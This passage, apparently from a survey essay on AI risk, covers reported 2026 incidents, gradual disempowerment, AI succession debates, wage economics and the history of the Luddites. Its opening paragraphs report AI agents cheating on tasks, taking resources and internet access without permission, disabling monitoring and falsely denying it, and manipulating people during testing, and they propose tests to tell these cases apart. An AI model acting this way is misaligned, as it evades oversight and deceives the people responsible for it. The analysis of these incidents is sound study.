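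Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe the same months very differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. In their account, agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, were active online in large numbers by June and were hacking other companies by July. They repeat the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of successive AI "civilizations", in which swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, gained resources and internet access, and investigated their own mortality. The agents reportedly chose leaders and put pressure on one another. Yudkowsky and colleagues also mention a separate incident in which an Anthropic model manipulated people during cybersecurity testing.

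Words such as "civilization" and "mortality" make the agents sound more like a people than the evidence requires. Language models learn from human writing, so a group of them may discuss leadership and death because people do. Their actions are harder to dismiss, because if many agents independently found that outside resources would help with their tasks and then obtained them without permission, their behavior was close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

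The two accounts are also more compatible than their proponents suggest. The same incident can be both a "security failure" by people and a case of an agent "pursuing a goal past a limit." If a burglar climbs through an open window, the owner was careless, but the burglar still broke in. Anthropic's incidents involved both a badly configured test and models that ignored signs that the test had become real.

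The remaining disagreement is about the future. Korman expects better security to keep such incidents manageable. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect agents to improve at getting around limits faster than people improve at setting them. Several observations would help show which forecast is right.

| What investigators could check | If the problem is mainly poor security | If agents pursue goals past limits |
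|---|---|---|
| An agent meets a new barrier | It stops or asks for help | It looks for another way around |
| An agent gets clear proof that a system is real | Break-ins nearly disappear | Break-ins continue |
| An agent gains access or resources | It takes only what an open system offers | It seeks more than its task needs, or keeps it afterwards |
| Someone asks what the agent did | It reports its actions | It hides or denies them |
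| A more capable model faces the same controls | Incidents stay rare once the gaps are closed | Incidents become more common |

Anthropic's four cases give mixed evidence on these points. The models did not conceal what they were doing, which supports the more reassuring account. They also disregarded signs that the systems were real, but this is only weak evidence against that account because their instructions had told them the opposite. In a cleaner test, researchers would give the same models the same tasks inside a sealed copy of a network, truthfully telling half of them that it is a copy and giving the other half convincing evidence that it is real. If the second group broke in much less often, the main problem would be that the models had misjudged their situation.

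OpenAI's monitoring cases are more worrying. An agent that weakens the system watching it has removed one of the controls Korman relies on, and if it falsely denies doing so, the failure is harder to find. It matters whether the agent did this to finish an ordinary task or to avoid oversight for its own sake. To find out, investigators could repeat the task with an equally quick route that left the monitoring in place. An agent that interfered only to finish the task should take that route about as readily as the other, and would have no reason to interfere if instructed not to. If it kept disabling the monitor even when this slowed the task, over-persistence would no longer explain its behaviour.

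The most informative evidence would come from testing successive models against the same controls, and then against controls that security teams have improved. Gray Swan's results show that a highly capable model can cheat very little. But the results measure how often agents break rules, and the fear about superintelligence is also about what happens on the rare occasions when one does. A model would not be safer than its predecessor if it broke out half as often but was ten times harder to stop.

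## Displacement by gradual handover

The catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires an AI that opposes and overpowers people. Humans could also lose their place as the dominant cognitive agent without any revolt, by giving AI one job after another until nothing important depended on people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if AI improved in small steps and no system ever sought power. Carlsmith's calculation excludes this route because its fourth claim requires AI systems that seek power. Anyone who finds the route plausible therefore has reason to add something to Carlsmith's total.

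### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want. People get some of this deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without people.

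In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending about 70%. Farmers, drivers and baristas provide coffee because they want wages, and customers can buy it mainly because someone pays for their work too. Earlier machines, including those of the Industrial Revolution, took over particular tasks, and people moved into new ones. An AI that could do nearly all mental work could take the new tasks as well. Workers would then no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

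States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why governments built schools and extended the vote. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens because they depend on them less. Even a dictator needs guards and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government with automated police and soldiers would not face that risk, and could also use AI to detect a protest before it formed.

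Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. This limit weakens when AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it was an early example of a cultural pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily.

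Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they control less and less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the Indigenous cultures of North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure necessities such as land and energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

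### How one loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another would move the problem instead of solving it. If AI took people's wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens living on those payments would lose the bargaining power they had as taxpayers, and the government would gain power over them. They would depend entirely on the state's goodwill at a time when it needed them less.

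Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Aligning each AI system with its user would not prevent any of this. Every company's AI could do exactly what the company asked while the economy drifted away from what most people want.

This account of how power could shift is persuasive, but it is much less clear that the process would run to completion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power. Mass unemployment could bring strikes, riots or a change of government long before AI could maintain its own chip factories. The argument that lost influence would lead to extinction is weaker still, because a society could neglect people without starving them. Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction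 is plausible, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control in a way that leads to extinction.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition could also favour AI systems that gain influence, even if nobody designs them to. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks set out this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and developed it with co-authors in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Natural selection can act on anything, living or not, that varies and passes on its traits, as long as some traits lead to more copies. AI models fit this description because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that sell badly.

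Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it expands the influence of AI at people's expense, whether or not the AI has any such motive. A model that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable successors is selfish in this sense, even if the engineers asked for the help and are pleased with it.

Small advantages add up. Suppose two equally large companies use AI. One has people check every important decision and grows by 5% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 15%. After ten years the second company has about 71% of their combined business, and after twenty years about 86%. Most decisions across the two companies are now made without human oversight, even though nobody at the first company has changed their mind about it.

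People can also select for good behaviour. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and customers who saw Gray Swan's results could choose the model that cheats least. This works well for faults that buyers notice and that harm them directly, but badly when each buyer gains from giving AI more authority and everyone shares the harm, which is the case that worries Hendrycks. Regulation could change which companies succeed, for example by making unsupervised decisions expensive, but it would have to cover countries that compete with one another.

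### Does comparative advantage guarantee work?

Many economists would object that people will always have something to sell. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this objection in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, using the common comparison of humans facing AI to ants facing humans. Even if humans were as weak as ants, an AI might want to trade with them, because doing one task would leave it less time for others.

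This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo worked out in the early nineteenth century. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that AI running on a computer for an hour, or a person working for an hour, could produce either of the following:

| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Translated pages | 100 | 1 |
| Lessons of equal quality | 10 | 1 |

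The AI is better at both tasks, but it could translate ten pages in the time it takes to teach a lesson, whereas the person could translate only one page in the time they take to teach one. If the person trades a lesson for five translated pages, both gain, in line with Ricardo's principle: the person gets five pages instead of one, and the AI's owner gives up five pages instead of ten.

Suppose an hour of computer time costs $2. The AI can produce a lesson for 20 cents, so nobody will pay a human teacher more than that for a lesson of the same quality. The five pages the teacher received are worth 10 cents. Over a ten-hour day, the teacher can earn at most $2. The teacher can live on that if machines have also brought the cost of food and housing down to $1 a day, but not if it is $5. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from each trade, but not that the teacher earns enough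 to live on.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages in an economy where AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which does not. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary.

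Restrepo shows why AI would not keep specialising in some bottlenecks and leaving the others to people. As computing power grew, AI would produce more and more in its bottlenecks while people produced the same amount in theirs, and the shortage of human work would hold back the whole economy. Using some computing power on the human tasks too would then be worthwhile. Ricardo's original example doesn't rule this out, because only one of the two trading countries has to specialise. A large enough country can make both goods, and then it sets their relative price.

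Once AI does all bottleneck work, a worker's pay cannot exceed this amount:

wage ceiling = price of a unit of computing power × units needed to do the worker's job

The ceiling on wages stays above zero because computing power always has other uses. But it doesn't rise as the economy grows, so the share of national income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. Restrepo puts the capacity of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21. At the higher figure, eight billion brains have about eight million times the capacity of the computers. Computing power would have to grow that much before labour's maximum share fell to a half, and a hundred times more before it fell to about 1%. That looks distant, but the calculation assumes that replacing a worker takes as much computing power as a brain has, and AI might need far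 less.

Restrepo's results are more optimistic than the paper's title suggests. Fortune (2026) emphasises that much human work may never be important enough to automate. Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were not, workers could form a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to compete with the AI economy for them and could end up poorer. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would help to expand the supply of both. Even if total wages rose, some workers could earn less.

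The wage ceiling also assumes that AI can replace any worker at some price. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for a missing "human touch", and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. They probably would not, but people still pay to watch human chess players even though computers play much better. Jobs in which customers specifically want a human could therefore pay well, provided that the machines' owners choose to spend their money on them.

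Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds even if wages stay high, because it concerns bargaining power. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in the economy he models "we would not be missed". A strike in that economy would achieve little. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) write in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, that growth would no longer depend on human labour.

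### Ownership, votes and law

People could lose their jobs and still be in charge if they owned the machines, elected the government and wrote the laws. Pensioners in rich countries are already in much the same position. Few of them work, but they own a great deal and vote in large numbers, and governments are careful not to antagonize them.

Ownership is the simplest of these protections, since in Restrepo's model most income goes to whoever owns the computing power. He suggests that governments could distribute that income as a universal income or treat computing power as a public resource. Without such a policy, ownership would protect few people, because most own little. Even owners might lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power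 to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not starve, though, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

An owner can also have the legal right to control a business but be unable to exercise that right. If AI systems make thousands of investment decisions an hour, a shareholder can read and approve a summary written by another AI. The shareholder could insist on making the decisions personally, but would lose money to competitors who left them to AI.

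Votes and laws take effect because people carry them out. Officials implement what parliament decides, judges interpret it, and soldiers generally refuse to help a president who has lost an election stay in power. If AI does these jobs, protection against illegal orders depends on how the AI is built to respond to them and who can change that. An AI that reliably refused illegal orders might protect a constitution better than a human army, but one that obeyed whoever held the password would be much worse. Kulveit and colleagues give little attention to the possibility that AI could protect a constitution better.

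The evidence from rentier states is also mixed. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government has income other than taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials. Pensioners have a similar advantage, because the people who run the state have parents and expect to grow old. No country has yet tested whether voters can keep control of a state that does not need them.

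Kulveit and colleagues recommend acting before that happens. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of property, tax AI revenue and track measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Each restriction gives up some economic benefit, which creates a reason to evade it or move to a country without it. People can impose such rules now, and the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give them more time. But the rules would become harder to impose as people lost leverage, so waiting for clear evidence of harm is riskier than with most technologies.

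### Those who welcome displacement

The successionist idea that AI should inherit the world from humanity is older than today's AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, who would inherit its culture and eventually leave their biological parents behind. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority governs humanity, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should regard succession as an achievement.

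Yudkowsky could accept most of Sutton's forecast. They disagree about whether the outcome would be good, and calling it inevitable does not settle that. AI successors would also differ from children in an important way, because children do not normally take over the world while their parents' generation is still using it. These successors may not even be conscious. Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a future with dazzling technology but no conscious beings to enjoy it.

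*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes this attitude in San Francisco. It quotes the writer Ginevra Davis's line that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and Elon Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main one. But Teslo is more concerned about a more common view, "handoverism", in which people survive and live comfortably while a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes. Scott Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

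Handoverism combines technological optimism with a belief in displacement. Its supporters expect AI to take over and people to be better off for it. People can also change their attitude to a forecast without changing the forecast itself. A discussion on Kulveit's page at the forum LessWrong quotes an old comment by Matthew Barnett, who now works at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In Barnett's "tale of AI doom", AI and robots went from producing 10% of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. According to the discussion, his forecast is still much the same, but he now views it far more favourably.

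Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under a handover, or when most people would have agreed to one. This objection applies even if the AI is perfectly kind. Alexander's condition is also very hard to meet, because people would have to judge the intentions of a mind that far exceeds theirs, and might not be able to reverse the decision if they were wrong.

### The dispute of November 2026

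In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry agreed that this was inevitable, not that it was good. He published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).

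A week later the argument became a public quarrel between companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue, for example, that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, insisting on human control causes avoidable deaths. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic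 told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for people to keep agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused Axios of confusing AI governing society with AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. He opposes the first but thinks the second is often desirable, and gave driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as examples. He would still slow or stop some automation, particularly where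 it threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without adequate supervision. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report.

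Observers disagreed about whether to believe the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and considered the Axios framing uncharitable. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Most of the remarks Mills collected concern particular tasks, which fits Amodei's account, but an AI that distributed a whole economy's resources would be much closer to governing.

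That example also shows why the distinction is weak. A welfare ministry might let AI assess claims, then detect fraud, then draft new rules, and finally advise the minister on which draft to sign. Each step is a task, and each may improve the service. By the end, the minister still governs in law but has no independent way to judge what to sign. This is gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, and a ban on AI government would not prevent it. Castro quotes a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. It would be more useful to ask whether people can still understand AI's work, reverse it and do without it than whether AI is doing a "task".

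Lovely (2026) raises a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, that nobody voted to replace human workers with machines. This objection also applies to OpenAI and Meta, which are building the same kind of product as Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that AI companies agree to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes and put safeguards in place before each increase. Such limits would address the problem more directly than a slogan, if rivals could agree on them and check one another's compliance.

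Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan. Most of their leaders reject a handover, but he argues that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is worse or too unstable to last. He cites the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Barak's plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, but he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

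## The Luddites and the charge of Luddism

Critics of people who want to slow AI down often call them "Luddites". The original Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811, and people who use the name as an insult usually assume the Luddites were fools. To judge the comparison, it helps to know what the Luddites wanted and what happened to their wages.

### What the Luddites wanted

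The machine-breaking began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on complicated hand-worked machines called frames. Most knitters rented their frames, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. In *'Engines of Mischief'*, Randall (2006) explains that demand for stockings was falling and hosiers were cutting their rates. Investors had also bought frames to rent out, which brought more people into the trade, and some hosiers were using wide frames to make a cheaper kind of stocking.

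A traditional stocking was a knitted tube. A wide frame produced a flat sheet of cloth, which workers could cut up and sew together at the back. People with little training could operate the frame. Knitters had long used wide frames to make pantaloons without dispute. They objected to the "cut-ups" because they thought shoddy stockings would ruin the trade.

Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed a part called the jack-wire from frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without lasting damage. The hosiers refused to compromise, and on 11 March a crowd in Arnold broke fifty frames. About two weeks later, Nottingham's hosiers condemned the violence but recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings. The truce seems to have lasted through the summer, then failed as trade worsened.

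The frame-breakers signed their threats "Ned Ludd", after a legendary apprentice who had flattened a frame with a hammer. The framework knitters' *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, a declaration dated 1 January, lists the frames they meant to destroy, including those that made "spurious articles", those whose owners paid less than the prices agreed in 1809 and 1810, and those whose workers did not receive wages in coin. The knitters claimed that a charter from Charles II gave them the right to destroy these frames.

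The Luddites sometimes broke frames that were working at the full price. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a poster offering £200 for the men who broke five such frames near Nottingham. In February 1812 a local magistrate wrote that he could find no motive for some attacks, but that resentment of hosiers who underpaid had been "the leading feature". He added that the breakers seldom touched other property and had carefully returned some cloth that one of them had taken.

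In Yorkshire and Lancashire, by contrast, workers attacked machines because the machines replaced them. The Yorkshire Luddites were mainly cloth finishers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears. They wanted employers to remove the shearing frames that did the same job. In Lancashire and nearby Stockport, the targets included steam-powered looms. One letter-writer there told a manufacturer that the Luddites had planned to burn down his factory because of the machines inside, but were giving him seven days' warning for the sake of the other businesses in the building.

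Parliament had already made frame breaking punishable by seven to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The Frame Breaking Act of March 1812 raised the penalty to death, although Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. The government also deployed 12,000 troops, far more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies, as Hobsbawm (1952) points out in *The machine breakers*. After special trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men and transported others, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Judges seem to have relied on older laws for their death sentences, so the new Act served mainly as a threat. The Luddites had themselves threatened in December 1811 to kill anyone who informed on them.

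### Bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, called much of this machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, and a strike was in any case hard to organise among poor workers in scattered cottages who had no strike fund. If they broke the frames, nobody could take over their work, and the hosier who owned the frames lost money.

In 1814, the town clerk of Nottingham described how breaking machines could work as a bargaining tactic. Knitters were striking against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, so they could hurt it by stopping work. Most firms rented frames out and had much more control over their workers, and the clerk thought destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on those firms. The tactic was older than the Luddites. In the 1740s, Northumberland miners burned the machinery at the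 top of their pits and won a sizeable pay rise, though they had no quarrel with the machinery.

Hobsbawm accepts that other workers attacked machines out of hostility to the machines themselves, but argues that these workers were selective. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning machines with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble, because the presses did not threaten their position.

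This interpretation fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire. Randall agrees that later Victorians invented the image of the Luddites as blindly hostile to change, but still regards resistance to labour-saving technology as the one thing the regional movements shared.

Machine breaking sometimes worked, though it did not stop industrialisation as a whole anywhere. Wiltshire cloth finishers delayed mechanisation by rioting in 1802. After farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in 1830, the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Hobsbawm admits that he can't tell how much of this success was due to the workers, since many farmers and small manufacturers disliked the machines too.

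### What happened to the weavers

The best wage evidence concerns cotton handloom weavers, most of whom worked at home. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares them with workers in cotton factories. Wages here are in old pence, 240 to the pound.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly wage | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
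| Their average weekly wage | 121 | 124 |

After adjusting for prices, weavers' wages fell by more than half in these 14 years. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

Power looms cannot explain the whole fall in wages. Average pay in the cotton industry dropped by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, but in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 hand weavers. War had closed foreign markets, and weaving was easy to learn, so the trade had become crowded. The steam looms that Lancashire Luddites threatened in 1812 had therefore not yet taken much of their work. Their fear still proved well founded, as by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms and wages for hand weaving had continued to fall.

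Workers rioted against cotton-spinning machines in 1779, but cheap machine-made yarn created so much demand for weaving that displaced spinners could become weavers. When weaving was mechanised, weavers had no comparable trade to move to. Spinning already used machines, and factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820. Many handloom weavers also hated the idea of factory work, which meant long hours under supervision. Acemoglu and Johnson take this point from the historian E. P. Thompson, who argued that weavers lost both income and control over their working lives.

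Wages in the wider economy are harder to measure. Allen (2009) finds in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In Allen's model, the new technology increased the demand for capital, so profits took a larger share of income. Owners invested those profits, and wages caught up once there was enough capital for the new methods.

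Some economic historians dispute this account. Gregory Clark's figures show faster wage growth and slower output growth, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's price data. Nicholas Crafts accepts that what workers could buy with their pay lagged behind output, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because employers compare wages with the price of what they sell, while workers compare them with the price of what they buy. If cloth gets cheaper and bread does not, a weaver's wage can be worth as much cloth as before but buy less bread. Crafts therefore thinks machines shifted much less income from workers to owners than Allen believes. Handloom weavers' losses, however, appear in all the data.

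### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, he added a chapter on machinery to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and withdrew that opinion. He now thought that workers' belief that machines often harmed them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo gives the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 pays workers for a year. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine worth £7,500 instead, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. After taking the usual £2,000 profit, the capitalist has only £5,500 left to pay workers the next year, and can employ fewer than half as many as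 before.

The capitalist is no poorer, because the remaining workers and the machine can still produce a £2,000 profit. An owner can therefore have good reason to install a machine that makes workers as a group worse off. Ricardo had earlier assumed that whatever raised owners' income would also raise the total that workers lived on.

Ricardo did not conclude that Britain should restrict machinery. His example assumes that the machine arrives suddenly, whereas most real inventions spread gradually and owners pay for them out of new savings. Cheaper goods would also help owners save more, and in time those savings would fund jobs again. Above all, he feared that if Britain discouraged machines, capital would move abroad and the country would lose all the jobs instead of some.

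People who oppose a national pause in AI development similarly argue that it would move research abroad. This argument is stronger when the concern is jobs than when it is extinction. A country that keeps its factories at least keeps some of the work, but a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone, wherever it was built.

### How far the Luddites were right

The handloom weavers were right about their own future. Someone who was 20 in 1812 was nearly 50 when British wages began to rise steadily, and hand weaving of cotton never recovered. There is less evidence about the knitters and cloth finishers. The knitters were right that wide frames were lowering their pay, but weak demand and an overcrowded trade were also lowering it.

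For British workers as a whole, wages grew very slowly for a generation or more, but there was no mass unemployment. By Allen's figures, real wages in 1900 were two and a half times those of 1780, so machines did not keep workers poor forever. In their declaration, the knitters worried about the "utter ruin of our trade" and did not predict permanent poverty for workers in general.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the later recovery was not automatic. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, and the spread of voting rights and legal trade unions helped workers claim a share of the gains. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832. The Luddites might have broken fewer machines if they had been able to bargain or vote, although those rights would not have saved hand weaving.

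### Bill Joy and the Luddite Award

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy thought these technologies would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which required rare materials and the resources of a large government. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

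Some critics called Joy's policy neo-Luddism, but others raised serious objections that don't depend on that label. The futurist Ray Kurzweil asked whether people should tell cancer patients that researchers were cancelling their treatments because somebody might misuse the same technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued that a ban on advanced AI would fail because countries could easily hide their work. He preferred to speed up research on friendly AI.

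The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, gave a Luddite Award for what it considered each year's worst anti-technology ideas. In the public vote for 2015, "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" beat nine other nominees with 27%. The others included states that limited automatic licence-plate readers and a paper industry campaign against electronic labels. By this standard, almost anyone who wanted to restrict a technology could be called a Luddite, whatever their reason.

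Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, singled out Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that "of course" neither was personally a Luddite, but complained that they had given "aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse. He thought talk of doomsday would frighten politicians and the public into supporting less research and adoption. He wanted faster AI development for the sake of productivity, jobs and wages.

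Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark had replied while the voting was still open, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They wrote that thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters in favour of beneficial AI or against autonomous weapons. They added that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also warned about superhuman machines, and that if such people were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. Such examples can show that someone may love technology and still fear AI, but not that the fear is correct.

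Russell and Tegmark also defended early research on safety. They argued that the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so it was prudent to start before the answers were needed. They rejected the fear about funding too, because investment in AI had grown as the debate intensified. They insisted that the beneficial-AI movement wanted to ensure that AI research could continue, not to slow it, since an accident might destroy public confidence.

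### From safety research to calls for a halt

That last assurance is out of date. Russell and Tegmark signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

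Others have since protested and sued. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to call for a pause. Bowman (2026) uses the scene to illustrate *Get with the times*, an NPR article about what "Luddite" means today. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the plaintiffs want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

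These demands vary widely. A six-month pause would have delayed a few companies slightly, a ban on superintelligence would leave today's systems alone, and the lawsuit targets the next generation of models. None would require people to give up technology they already use, whereas the Luddites broke machines that were already in use. But many people do want to slow research, including some who built the systems, and Dario Amodei's September essay shows that the head of a leading AI company now supports the idea. It would therefore be misleading to repeat the 2015 reply as though nobody wanted to slow research.

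### Are they hostile to technology?

The charge of Luddism can mean that people who worry about AI dislike technology in general, which is false of most of the best-known ones. Atkinson conceded that it is false of Musk and Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares want more nuclear power and genetic engineering. Someone can want to stop one technology because it might kill everyone without being hostile to technology in general, just as a doctor can oppose one drug without being hostile to medicine.

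A few people do reject most modern technology. In 1990 the writer Chellis Glendinning tried to reclaim the name "Luddite" in "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto", which proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and genetic-engineering technologies. This programme went much further than anything the framework knitters wanted, since they made their living from machines.

Many people who defend the word today use it in something closer to its historical sense. Andi Zeisler's July 2026 article for Salon, *It's time to reclaim the Luddite*, argues that the usual story turns a labour uprising into a "destructive tantrum". Her own concern is how technology companies capture people's attention. She cites Senator Chris Murphy, who in May urged university graduates to resist efficiency and criticised companies that ignore their workers and communities, but told the graduates that he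 was not a Luddite. Some people now proudly call themselves Luddites. High-school students in Brooklyn, for example, founded a Luddite Club to spend time away from their smartphones.

This reclaimed Luddism is only loosely connected to the doomsday threat theory. A self-described Luddite may object to workplace surveillance and think superintelligence is a fantasy, and someone who fears extinction from AI may use it all day.

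### Do their warnings feed opposition?

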